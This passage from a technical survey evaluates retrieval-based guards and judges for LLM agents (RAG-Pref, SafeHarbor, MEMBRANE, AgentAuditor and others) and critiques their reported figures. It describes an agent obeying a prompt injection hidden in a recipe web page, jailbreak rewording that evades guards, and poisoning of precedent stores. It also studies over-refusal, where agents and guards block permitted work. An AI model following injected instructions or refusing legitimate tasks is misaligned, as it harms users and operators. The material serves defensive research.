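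The equation is correct, but it has no term for safety. Suppose a model refuses a certain attack half the time and carries it out the other half. With only these two outcomes, its entropy is 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits whether the bad examples lead the model to refuse 90% of the time or to copy them and carry out the attack 90% of the time, so the contrastive information is the same in both cases. A positive value shows that the bad examples affect the response, but only an experiment can show whether the effect is good.

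The theorem also does not guarantee that a real model will become more certain when an operator turns retrieval on. Its proof uses the rule that extra knowledge can only lower average uncertainty. In that rule, H(Y | X) describes a model's responses averaged over all the examples it might have received. A model that receives no examples can behave quite differently, and adding examples may make its responses more varied.

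The paper also estimates that the bad examples accounted for an average of 29% of the total reduction in uncertainty on AlpacaEval 2 and 32% on MT-Bench, two benchmarks in which a language model rates answers to chat requests. These percentages measure only uncertainty on ordinary chat, so they don't show how much of the rise in refusals came from bad examples.

Scores on the same benchmarks are better evidence for the method. The tests used versions of Llama-3-8B trained in five different ways, with good and bad responses retrieved from a public collection of rated answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the version trained with DPO beat the comparison answers 12.9% of the time with no retrieval, 16.8% with good examples only and 19.5% with both good and bad examples. Across all 15 combinations of training method and score, RAG-Pref beat ordinary RAG, and it beat the no-retrieval baseline in 14 and tied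 in the other. Here ordinary RAG drew on the same good examples, so the comparison comes closer to measuring what bad examples add. Some of the advantage could still come from a longer prompt with more examples.

### Harmless lookalikes and attacks inside web pages

An agent could score perfectly on the attack tests by refusing everything. Halloran checked for this in 2025 with 171 harmless requests, and all the models accepted nearly all of them under every method. But these requests were plainly harmless, such as everyday file tasks for a student or a business executive. Legitimate requests that look like the attacks are harder to judge. System administrators, for example, ask for help with access keys and settings files, and the wording alone may not show whether a key belongs to the user or to an intruder. Neither version of the work tests how often RAG-Pref leads a model to refuse these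 requests.

The near-perfect acceptance rate on the harmless requests is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method of judging also favoured a good result. When choosing a judge, Halloran required it to mark responses to these same 171 requests as acceptances. The judge then rechecked only harmless requests that seemed to have been refused and attacks that seemed to have been accepted, so its corrections could only improve the scores.

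Halloran's own demonstration of an attack raises a different difficulty. A web page with a chili recipe had an instruction at the bottom. A user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to save the page in a searchable store and later asked about a topic named in the instruction. The agent found the instruction and followed it, which gave the attacker access to the computer. In a second demonstration, the agent called the instruction suspicious but still carried it out, because the user had permitted it to perform any actions the search returned.

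Halloran tested RAG-Pref only on attacks placed directly in the user's message. In the recipe case, the user's message is an innocent question, so a search based on it would probably return harmless examples. To catch the attack, the harness would have to search again using the text of the web page or the action the agent was about to take.

The tests also used fixed attacks, whereas an attacker who knew about the two stores could reword a request until it resembled the harmless examples more than the stored attacks. All the models were small and open, and stronger commercial models may differ in how often they refuse without help and how well they use the examples. The code and data for RAG-Pref are public, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

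### Safe and unsafe records of whole runs

An agent can begin a task safely and go wrong several steps later, which a test of single responses would miss. In *ATHENA*, Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) retrieved records of complete runs instead. They created 180 scenarios in eight areas, including smart vehicles and medical devices. They used 150 to generate safe and unsafe runs for retrieval and kept 30 for testing. For each test request, they retrieved the safe run and the unsafe run whose original requests were most similar to it. The prompt showed the agent's actions in both runs and an evaluator's explanation of why each was safe or unsafe.

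GPT-3.5 simulated the tools, and GPT-4-Turbo rated the results. The table gives the share of runs that GPT-4-Turbo rated as having no risk or at most a possible mild risk.

| Model | No examples | Random pair | Similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58% | 50% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 86% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 46% | 62% |
| Llama-3-70B | 46% | 62% | 67% |

Averaged over the four models, the safety rate was 61% with no examples, 61% with random pairs and 71% with similar pairs, so the average gain came entirely from choosing relevant examples. Random examples produced most of the gain in Han's chat experiments, but Han used a base model, whereas these four models could already answer requests.

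However, with only 30 test cases, the margin of error for a single model at a rate of 61% is about 17 points. Even if all four models' runs count as independent, the ten-point advantage of similar pairs over random ones has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

Sadhu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with single examples. Its safety rate was 62% with only a safe run in the prompt, 62% with only an unsafe run and 68% with both. They conclude that the contrast helps, but the six-point difference is only about two of the 30 cases. The paired prompt also contained twice as many examples, so a prompt with two safe runs would have been a useful comparison.

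One of their pairs shows why the contrast can be hard to interpret. The new request was to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead on a highway. In the retrieved safe run, a user asked for a cruising speed of 100 miles per hour on a busy highway and the agent refused. In the unsafe run, a user asked the agent to adjust the speed to the traffic, and it did so without asking permission. Because the runs differ in both the request and the response, an agent could conclude that it should ask before changing the speed, or that it should refuse all requests about driving. Pairing a good and a bad response to the same request would make this kind of misreading less likely.

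With the similar pairs, helpfulness rose by one to seven points in all four models, but the measure gives credit only for tasks completed safely, so it partly repeats the safety score. The helpfulness ratings are also less reliable than the safety ratings. Agreement between GPT-4-Turbo and human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.74 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness.

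Sadhu and colleagues also added a critic, a second model that reviews each planned step and can stop the run. With no examples in the prompt, the critic raised Gemini's safety rate from 79% to 93% but cut its helpfulness from 48% to 17%. With a similar pair in the prompt, the critic cut Gemini's helpfulness less, from 51% to 28%, and the other three models also lost less than they had without examples. This may be because the agents proposed fewer steps that the critic had to reject.

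## Checking requests and actions against stored cases

Retrieved cases and rules can go to a guard instead of the agent's prompt, and the guard uses them to decide whether to block a request or planned action.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows why this separation can matter. Its test agent answers questions using hospital databases, and each user's role determines which databases that user may read. Running on GPT-4 without access rules, the agent could answer every test question correctly. When the team wrote the rules into its system prompt, it answered only 3.2% of the permitted requests correctly. The published rates imply that it wrongly refused about 45 of the 154 permitted requests and failed at 104 others. With a separate guard checking access, it answered all 154 correctly. This is an extreme case, since a web agent with only six rules in its prompt still completed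 71% of its permitted tasks.

A guard can also stop an action that the agent attempts despite its instructions, and one guard can protect several agents. However, every check adds time, and each mistaken block stops legitimate work.

### Flagged documents as tripwires

The simplest design needs no second language model. *RAR* (retrieval-augmented rejection; Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) adds decoy documents to an ordinary RAG store. Each decoy describes a harmful intention and is tagged for rejection. The program runs its usual top-k search and rejects the request before the model receives it if the results contain too many decoys or a decoy ranks too high. In their tests, Buonocore and Parimbelli set these cut-offs at half of the retrieved documents and at first place in the ranking.

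The operator can easily update the guard by adding a decoy when a new kind of harm appears, or ordinary documents on a subject where the guard blocks too much. The operator can also trace each rejection to a particular document.

The test used HarmfulQA, a collection of harmful questions on 98 subtopics, and safe questions on the same subjects. A language model without safety restrictions wrote decoys for each subtopic. The table compares RAR with the refusals of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

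| Filter | Unsafe requests blocked | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| RAR | 88.8% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 2.2% |
| RAR, then Claude | 90.8% | 28.1% |

RAR caught more unsafe requests than any other single filter, but it also blocked four times as many safe ones as Claude did. The test questions came from the same subtopics as the decoys, so the results are weak evidence of how well RAR handles harms for which nobody has written a decoy.

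The safe and unsafe questions could be very close in subject. One safe question expressed curiosity about chemical reactions that release energy, while an unsafe one asked how to cause an explosion with household materials. A decoy about explosives would probably be close to both questions.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

False alarms matter more than their rate suggests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and its guard catches 90% of the harmful requests but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones:

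correct blocks = 100 × 0.90 = 90

wrong blocks = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Only 90 of the 585 blocked requests, or 15%, are harmful. The guard also lets ten harmful requests through.

These numbers are illustrative, but a false positive rate (the share of harmless requests blocked) of 5% is realistic. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which classifies prompts by their embeddings, reports 5.4%. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 4.8% on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a request to "kill" a computer process. At RAR's rates, the same 10,000 requests would produce 89 correct blocks and 2,673 wrong ones. There would probably be fewer wrong blocks in practice, because ordinary requests should resemble the decoys less than RAR's test questions did.

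Many benchmarks use equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, which makes the problem hard to see. With 5,000 of each, the guard in the example would make 4,500 correct blocks and 250 wrong ones, so 95% of its blocks would be correct. If 1% of requests were harmful, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% for even half of its blocks to be correct.

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but this works only if attacks score higher than harmless requests. Suppose a stored attack that adds an outsider's access key to a settings file has the embedding (4, 0, 3). An administrator's request to add her own key has the embedding (2, 1, 2). An attacker's request that disguises the stored attack as a different task has the embedding (0, 3, 4).

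cosine for the administrator = 14 / (5 × 3) ≈ 0.93

cosine for the disguised attack = 12 / (5 × 5) = 0.48

Any threshold low enough to catch the disguised attack also blocks the administrator.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure in DonkeyRail, a guard that compares texts to stop harmful instructions from spreading between agents. With a threshold calibrated to reduce false alarms, DonkeyRail still flagged 15 legitimate replies and caught only one output that would have changed a later agent's behaviour. A reworded instruction can keep its effect while sharing few words with the original, whereas a legitimate summary or quotation shares many.

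### Looking for the intent behind the wording

*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses stored cases to interpret a request instead of just matching the request against them. The store holds known jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model do something it would otherwise refuse. The guard retrieves relevant examples and uses them to infer what the user really wants and which trick the wording relies on. For example, if a user asks for dangerous instructions as research for a novel, the guard treats this as a plain request for those instructions, which is easier to judge.

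The operator can cover a new kind of attack by adding examples of it to the store, without retraining a model. The operator can also adjust the guard's balance between catching attacks and accepting harmless requests. A bank, for example, might accept more false alarms on requests for transfers than on questions about opening hours.

Yang and colleagues tested the guard on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. They report that the guard substantially weakened two strong jailbreak methods, one based on persuasion and one that repeatedly refines the wording, while rejecting few harmless requests.

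*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on 320 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, reworded with six jailbreak methods, and on 320 harmless requests. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, the share of harmful requests that failed ranged from 39%, for a jailbreak method that keeps searching for new strategies, to 89%. The system refused only 3 to 4% of the harmless requests. The system competes with Choi and colleagues' own guard, so they may not have tuned it as well as its designers would have.

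### Storing exceptions with prohibitions

If a store contains only attacks, a guard can retrieve examples of requests to block but none of requests to allow. *RAG-Pref* put both good and bad examples in the agent's prompt. Two recent guards similarly store each prohibition with the harmless cases it should not cover.

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) arranges these pairs in a tree. The upper levels represent broad types of risk and direct the search, while each leaf holds a prohibition and an exemption. For example, a leaf might prohibit deleting logs to hide an intrusion but exempt routine removal of old logs.

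The team built the tree from a public collection of 4,956 harmful and 13,793 harmless cases. A language model reworded the attacks to look more innocent, for example by splitting a harmful goal into ordinary-looking steps. Some existing guards depend on attacks being familiar, so they detected fewer of the reworded versions. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 90% to 30%, and GPT-4o's fell from 99% to 82%.

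For each attack, the program retrieves the three closest harmless cases, and a language model writes a prohibition and an exemption from them. If the attack is unlike every existing group of cases, it starts a new group. Otherwise, the program either gives it a new leaf or uses it to refine the rules in the closest leaf. The choice depends on the change in a group's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

gain = H with the new case − H without it

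Here pᵢ is larger for cases closer to the centre of the group. Liu and colleagues treat a large gain in H as a sign of a new kind of attack, but the formula seems to produce larger gains for familiar cases. In a group of four equally close cases, H is 2 bits. A fifth case at the same distance raises it by 0.32 bits, while a distant case with a tenth of the weight raises it by only 0.12. The program may therefore create new leaves for familiar attacks and merge unusual ones into existing leaves.

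When a request arrives, a small trained network estimates whether it is harmful, and the program finds the closest harmless case in the store. Requests that look clearly harmless skip further checks. The agent's own language model checks the rest against the retrieved prohibitions and exemptions. Checks took 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for GuardAgent.

The table gives refusal rates on AgentHarm, which includes harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

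| Model | Harmful refused, without → with SafeHarbor | Harmless refused, without → with SafeHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% → 93.2% | 50.0% → 25.0% |
| Mistral-8B | 0% → 86.9% | 0% → 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 89.2% | 0% → 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.3% → 84.9% | 2.8% → 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% → 84.1% | 18.7% → 14.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.8% → 94.3% | 1.1% → 17.6% |

SafeHarbor helped most on models that refused few harmful tasks on their own, but it also increased over-refusal on most models. GPT-4o was an exception, refusing half of the harmless tasks without a guard and only a quarter with one. A guard that only blocks requests could not reduce refusals, so the retrieved rules must also influence the agent's own replies.

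Detection was lower on Agent-SafetyBench, a broader set of 2,000 test cases. With SafeHarbor, GPT-4o, Mistral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused only 38 to 62% of the cases that required tools.

Removing the exemptions from Qwen2.5-7B's guard raised refusals of harmful tasks from 89% to 94%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 9% to 25%. At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, keeping the exemptions would let through five more harmful requests and prevent about 1,570 wrong refusals. Most ordinary requests look less suspicious than AgentHarm's harmless tasks, so the exemptions would probably prevent fewer wrong refusals in practice.

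Choi and colleagues' guard, MEMBRANE, stores similar pairs but organises them by the attacker's strategy instead of the subject, so a new attack can match an old entry on a different subject. For example, one entry covers requests for weapons instructions presented as fiction or research. It blocks those that ask for operational details and allows related requests, such as brainstorming safety protocols. For agents, an entry also describes the intended action and when it is safe.

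MEMBRANE's guard learns from pairs of harmful and harmless requests. After each pair, a language model decides whether to create, change or delete an entry, or leave the store alone. Ordinary code rejects duplicates and badly formed entries. To check a new request, MEMBRANE runs an embedding search that returns more entries than the guard needs. A language model then discards those that do not apply, and the guard decides using the rest. *SafetyMem*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, also updates its store, refining rules after detection failures.

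On HarmBench, Qwen3-8B with MEMBRANE refused 78 to 100% of the reworded harmful requests and 3 to 6% of the harmless ones. On AgentHarm, it refused 47 to 99% of the harmful tasks and 7 to 14% of the harmless ones. Persuasive rewording was the hardest to detect in both tests. Removing the paired conditions from the entries again caused more false alarms, with refusals of harmless AgentHarm tasks rising from 6% to 21%.

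Choi and colleagues also left each jailbreak method out of the initial store, then let the guard learn while it handled requests of that type. As it learned, the success rate of persuasive attacks on AgentHarm fell from 74% to 35%, but refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5% to 17%. The benchmark supplied a harmless counterpart for each attack. An operator deploying the guard would have to write these counterparts, or have a model write them, for it to learn in the same way.

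An attacker might also corrupt a store that keeps learning. When the team planted false entries directly in MEMBRANE's store, few extra attacks got through, but refusals of harmless HarmBench requests rose from 11% to 32%. Giving unreviewed entries less weight in the search brought the refusal rate back to 11%.

### Checking the action itself

A request may not reveal what the agent will do, as when Halloran's agent followed an instruction hidden in a recipe page. Some guards therefore check each action the agent plans.

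Xiang and colleagues' guard uses retrieved cases to write a checking program. It searches for earlier agent inputs and outputs that need the fewest character changes to match the current ones. Using these cases as examples, a language model plans the check and turns the plan into code, which then allows or denies the action. In one test, a nurse's request required the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses could not use the diagnosis database. A language model that checked the request without code wrongly added diagnosis to the nurse's permissions. The guard's code compared the required and permitted databases exactly and denied the request.

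With GPT-4, GuardAgent caught 97.5% of forbidden database requests and 80% of forbidden web actions, with no false alarms. The published figures imply that it wrongly blocked some of the 100 permitted web tasks with each of the three Llama models tested, including 14 with Llama-3.1-70B. However, the paper reports that GuardAgent never reduced the agents' performance.

These results provide little evidence about how useful the search is. Each store began with one or three handwritten examples, and the guard retrieved that same number, so at first it retrieved every example. Removing the examples and the ready-made checking functions together lowered accuracy on the hospital requests from 98.7% to 90.8%, but this does not show how much each contributed.

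*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) stores a list of safety checks for each type of action and revises it during use. Before an agent moves a file, for example, the guard can check whether this would overwrite another file with the same name. It has to look in the folder to find out, because the command itself looks harmless. One language model retrieves and edits the checks for similar actions. A second removes unhelpful ones, including those that block legitimate actions, and runs the rest, with tools if necessary.

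On Safe-OS, a set of computer tasks, AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet allowed 95.6% of normal actions, while Claude acting as a guard without AGrail allowed only 50%. With AGrail, hidden instructions never succeeded, deliberate sabotage succeeded 3.8% of the time, and actions made dangerous by their surroundings succeeded 5% of the time. Attacks hidden in web pages to steal user data succeeded more often, 6% of the time in one form and 28% in another.

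Luo and colleagues also compared the guard with and without its memory on web tasks like GuardAgent's. Claude's accuracy was 95.6% without stored checks, 96.5% with a fixed store and 99.1% with a store that was continually revised. The weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 67.9%, 70.9% and 84.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from revising the store. However, GPT-4o-mini's results also varied considerably with the order of the tasks, so an early mistake may affect later checks.

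*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from written policies instead of past cases. GPT-4o extracts rules from a document and rewrites them as conditions that a program can check. When an agent proposes an action, the guard retrieves only the rules linked to that action. It also retrieves records of earlier successful checks, which it uses to plan how to gather the facts it needs.

Because some extracted rules may be wrong, each has a weight learned from examples. The guard compares two possibilities, acting and not acting:

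score = exp(sum of the weights of the rules satisfied)

allow the action if P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

P is the score converted to a probability, and the operator can raise ε to make the guard stricter. Suppose two rules have weights of 2 and 1, and deleting a file would break the first. If the program considers only deleting and not deleting, deleting has a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.12 and not deleting has a probability of 0.88. The difference is −0.76, so the guard blocks the deletion when ε = 0.

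Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on web tasks in which attackers had altered either the agent's memory or the web page. It classified 90 to 92% of runs correctly, wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs on average, and identified 90% of the broken rules. GPT-4o identified only 32% when given the whole policy at once. Checking every rule in turn identified 69 to 75%, but it took more than twice as long as ShieldAgent and wrongly flagged 15 to 18% of safe runs. Retrieval helped here by limiting the check to relevant rules.

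These guards performed much worse when Choi and colleagues tested them on AgentHarm tasks reworded as jailbreaks. The table gives the range of results across six jailbreak methods and includes TrustAgent, which retrieves written safety regulations.

| Guard | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| TrustAgent | 85–100% | 73–85% |
| ShieldAgent | 65–89% | 52–54% |
| GuardAgent | 64–92% | 52–53% |
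| AGrail | 44–73% | 28–32% |
| MEMBRANE | 47–99% | 7–14% |

Chen and colleagues reported a false positive rate of only 3.9% for ShieldAgent on AgentHarm, but they used GPT-4o for much of the checking and supplied suitable policies. Choi and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen3-8B. GuardAgent and ShieldAgent were also designed to enforce an operator's stated rules, not to recognise disguised harmful requests. An operator therefore cannot assume that a published false positive rate will hold for another model or kind of rule.

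False alarms also accumulate when a guard checks every action. If the guard has an independent 5% chance of blocking each harmless action, a task of 20 harmless actions has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of at least one wrong block.

*Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026) describes a guard that compares a robot's new commands with records of unsafe ones. Each record contains the command, its surroundings and the harm it caused, such as a vase broken by a push. The guard also turns repeated patterns into general rules, and after 200 interactions it had condensed 78 records into 12 rules. When the robot planned to push a glass vase, the guard found a close match, blocked the command and requested another plan. The robot then went around the vase.

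The team started the store with ten violations and tested a wheeled robot in 50 scenarios. The safety rate was 94% with the memory, 78% with fixed rules and 52% with no guard. The robot completed 97% of its tasks with the memory and 98% with no guard, and the false positive rate was 3%. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and 50 scenarios can cover only a few of the hazards a robot might meet. Learned rules can also be too broad. One blocks pushing anything fragile, which could stop a robot from moving a trolley of glasses. The guard can learn from a single accident, but it may need that accident to learn about a hazard unlike anything in its store, unless an operator records the danger in advance.

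## Judging agent transcripts with retrieved precedents

A guard must assess each action before it runs. Developers can read the whole transcript afterwards, but agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers often use another language model to judge whether each one is safe.

Such a judge can miss harm that no single step reveals. Suppose a user asks an office agent to have a printer address 300 invitations. The agent opens the customer file, copies it to a shared folder, lets anyone with the link open the folder, and emails the link to the printer. Each step is ordinary office work, but the file also lists phone numbers and account balances, which anyone who obtains the link can now read. To notice the leak, the judge has to connect the contents of the file with a sharing setting several steps later, and nothing in the wording sounds alarming. Luo, Dai and colleagues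 (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, give a similar example, in which a financial assistant makes a series of valid transfers that together lock up money the customer needs. (This is not the team behind AGrail, despite the shared surnames.)

In one test, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking flagged only 48% of the unsafe transcripts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all of them, but a quarter of its flags were false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared Claude's judgements with human ones and found that Claude caught at least 95% of unsafe responses, but only 50 to 69% of its flags were correct.

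Showing the judge similar cases that people have already assessed could reduce both errors. Unsafe precedents show which combinations of steps to look for, and safe ones show what the judge can let pass.

### From a transcript to its precedents

AgentAuditor starts with a collection of transcripts. A language model reads each one and writes three short tags describing the scenario, the risk and the agent's behaviour. For the invitations, these might be "file sharing", "privacy leak" and "shared full customer file by open link". An embedding model then embeds the transcript and each tag separately.

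Next, the program chooses which transcripts will serve as precedents. It weights each transcript's four embeddings by fixed amounts, joins them into one list of numbers, and compresses the list. A clustering algorithm called FINCH links every transcript to its nearest neighbour, treats linked transcripts as a cluster, and repeats this on the clusters' averages to form larger clusters. The program picks the level of grouping whose number of clusters is closest to a tenth of the number of transcripts, and keeps the most central transcript from each cluster. In the three main tests, this left 24 to 73 precedents, or 4 to 9% of the collection.

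Humans label each precedent "safe" or "unsafe". The language model explains the label by going through the user's request, the agent's thinking, any outside resources and the agent's response. Its instructions forbid it to question the label.

To judge a new transcript, the program finds the eight precedents with the most similar overall content, then reranks them by their tags:

score = w₁ × cos(scenarios) + w₂ × cos(risks) + w₃ × cos(behaviours)

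The top three go into the judge's prompt with their explanations. The example below uses invented similarity scores and equal weights of one third, and keeps two of three candidates.

| Precedent | Label | Content | Scenario | Risk | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders invitations from a printer after confirming the price | Safe | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Removes phone numbers from a guest list before sending it to a caterer | Safe | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
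| Posts a staff rota with home addresses through a public link | Unsafe | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The order for invitations has the most similar content but doesn't help the judge assess the leak, so reranking drops it. The other two precedents show that sharing private details through a public link is unsafe and that removing the details first makes it safe. The office agent used a public link without removing anything, so both precedents support a verdict of "unsafe".

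This depends on accurate tags. The judge model writes the tags itself and is instructed to enter "None Applicable" when it finds no risk. If it misses the leak when tagging, the reranking will favour harmless precedents and reinforce the mistake.

### Why F1 needs a second number

AgentAuditor's headline result is an F1 score of 96.3%, from Gemini on R-Judge, an older collection of short agent transcripts labelled safe or unsafe. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are really unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe transcripts that the judge flags:

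F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published rates imply that Gemini caught 287 of 298 unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged 11 safe ones. Precision and recall are both 287/298 (96.3%), so F1 is also 96.3%.

F1 gives no direct credit for recognising safe transcripts, so a judge that flags almost everything can still score well. Without precedents, Llama-3.1-8B did this on R-Judge and scored 70.2%. OpenAI's o3-mini missed more than half of the unsafe transcripts but raised few false alarms, and scored only 59.4%. Yet o3-mini's accuracy, the share of all transcripts judged correctly, was 69%, while Llama's was only 55%. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 69.0% on R-Judge, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. The accuracy would be only 53%, so accuracy is a useful check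 on F1.

### Results by judge

R-Judge's transcripts average only 2.6 turns and 206 words. Luo and colleagues built a larger collection, ASSEBench, by running three models on tasks from four existing safety benchmarks. They reduced 13,587 transcripts to 2,293, which cover 15 types of risk and 29 scenarios. Of these, 1,476 concern safety, meaning harm from the agent's own failures, and 817 concern security, meaning attacks from outside.

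Experts labelled every transcript, marked the borderline ones, and then relabelled the borderline safety cases under two standards. The strict standard treats any plausible route to harm as unsafe, while the lenient one requires clear evidence. In one transcript, an agent refuses to help a user find pirated films but explains tools that can get round a content filter. This transcript is unsafe under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one. In total, 835 transcripts are unsafe under the strict standard and 575 under the lenient one, so the correct label depends on the standard for at least 260 transcripts, or 18%.

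Precedents can convey a standard that is hard to write down. Giving Claude leniently labelled precedents raised the precision of its flags under the lenient standard from 60% to 74%, while recall fell only from 99% to 97%.

The table shows each judge's accuracy without and with precedents.

| Judge | R-Judge | ASSEBench, safety | ASSEBench, security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% → 96% | 68% → 91% | 72% → 93% |
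| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% → 94% | 82% → 87% | 77% → 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% → 94% | 77% → 87% | 69% → 90% |
| QwQ-32B | 76% → 96% | 76% → 88% | 69% → 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% → 75% | 54% → 76% | 50% → 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70% → 75% | 62% → 77% | 54% → 78% |
| ShieldAgent (trained judge) | 81% | 85% | 84% |

Precedents improved all ten models in the study on every collection, but the two smallest remained well behind. ShieldAgent, which is unrelated to the guard of the same name, is a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained on 4,000 labelled transcripts. It did better than the original Qwen-2.5-7B with precedents, so training worked better than precedents for a small judge. A more recent trained guard has also caught up with the large judges. *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports that it reached 91.5% accuracy on ASSEBench's safety transcripts, slightly above Gemini with precedents.

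### Relevant precedents and doubtful figures

Luo and colleagues varied the precedents given to Gemini on R-Judge.

| Precedents in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| All 24 | 72.0% |
| Three at random | 82.8% |
| Those ranked fourth to sixth | 91.3% |
| Top three, chosen without tags | 94.1% |
| Top three | 96.1% |

Random precedents added less than two points and the closest ones added 15, so nearly all the benefit came from relevance. This resembles ATHENA's result with records of whole runs, where random examples gave no overall gain. The judge did worse with all the precedents than with none.

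However, some of the published figures look like copying errors. Gemini with written reasoning but no precedents has the same F1, recall and accuracy on R-Judge as GPT-4.1 unaided. Its result with precedents but no written reasoning is identical to DeepSeek V3's unaided result. Two such matches are unlikely to be chance, so it is unclear how much the written reasoning contributes. The figure for random precedents also reappears in a separate test with corrupted precedents. In the main results, Qwen-2.5-32B has the same R-Judge scores as QwQ-32B, including 95.6% accuracy, but its accuracy is only 79.1% in a comparison of computing costs.

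The method is also sensitive to the embedding size and clustering algorithm. With embeddings of 384 or 768 numbers instead of 512, Gemini's accuracy on R-Judge fell to 91.7% and 93.6% respectively. Replacing FINCH with other clustering algorithms lowered it to between 84% and 87%. The team compared these settings on the same R-Judge transcripts it used for the headline result of 96%, so part of that accuracy may come from choosing settings that happened to suit those transcripts.

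### Is this human-level accuracy?

Luo and colleagues claim that their best judge, Gemini with precedents, is as accurate as a human expert. They asked experts to label 50 transcripts from each of six collections. Gemini matched the experts' average accuracy on R-Judge (96.1% against 95.7%) and on transcripts from AgentHarm, and came within about a percentage point of it on ASSEBench's security transcripts. It was three to four points behind on the other three collections, including ASSEBench's safety transcripts. With only 50 transcripts per collection, the human averages have a margin of error of roughly six points, so neither the matches nor the gaps are certain.

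The experts in this comparison worked alone and without a search engine, while those who set ASSEBench's labels discussed the difficult cases. The comparison therefore supports a claim about one unaided expert, not about a panel reviewing a serious incident.

The judge also had precedents chosen to represent the collection on which it was tested. Luo and colleagues state that they excluded these precedents from the tests, but the published accuracies match fractions of the full collections. For example, the published 96.10% matches 542 correct out of the full 564 transcripts, while no fraction of the 540 left after removing the precedents rounds to that figure. If the precedents stayed in, removing them would lower Gemini's accuracy by less than one percentage point on the three main collections.

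Accuracy on unfamiliar cases matters more than accuracy on cases from the same collection as the precedents. With precedents from R-Judge, Gemini's accuracy on ASSEBench was 86% for safety and 85% for security. That is five and eight points lower than with ASSEBench's own precedents, but still well above the 68% and 72% it reached without precedents. Some of the method's benefit therefore carries over to another collection. The two collections are not entirely separate, though, because one of ASSEBench's four sources had borrowed cases from R-Judge.

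A judge can do much worse when the records and labelling rules differ more. *BraveGuard* (2026) trained a guard on its own records of agents using computers, and the guard judged only 57.8% of R-Judge's transcripts correctly. That guard was trained rather than given precedents, but precedents also reflect the habits of the people who labelled them.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of AgentAuditor's results. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses judges with a similar memory to measure how pressure from users and other agents affects safety, but it shares a lead author with AgentAuditor. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) adapts the method to assess whether coding agents do unnecessary defensive work, and separates precedents from test cases more strictly. A judge without memory first assessed pairs of runs. The researchers then sampled 32 tasks so that the precedents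 would include pairs in which the judge had flagged both runs, one or neither. Two experts labelled all 64 runs and settled every disagreement. The researchers froze the set of precedents before testing, and no task appeared in both the precedents and the test.

### How far a wrong precedent spreads

A mislabelled precedent can affect every case it is retrieved for, whereas a person who mislabels one transcript affects only that transcript. With 24 precedents and three in each prompt, the average precedent is used to judge one case in eight.

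The explanations make this worse. The model may not question a label, so it argues for a wrong one just as it would for a right one, and later judgements can follow that argument. When the team reversed the labels of six of the 24 precedents, Gemini's accuracy on R-Judge fell from 96.1% to 83.3%. The errors removed about 86% of the gain over the 81.2% it scored without precedents, though the team describes the method as robust because accuracy stayed above that baseline. With half of the labels wrong, the judge did worse than with no precedents.

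An attacker could also write the misleading argument deliberately. Replacing one of the three precedents in each prompt with a forged one cut accuracy to 82.7%. Corrupting the store indirectly was harder. Adding six mislabelled transcripts to the collection before clustering did not lower accuracy, and none of them became a precedent. Adding 56 lowered accuracy to 91.8%.

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) raises a similar concern about an earlier judging system. Tests of that system suggested that its memory had limited benefit and might pass on errors. AgentAuditor's store is at least small enough for people to check in full, since two reviewers could read 24 precedents and their explanations in a day.

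### Searching thousands of transcripts

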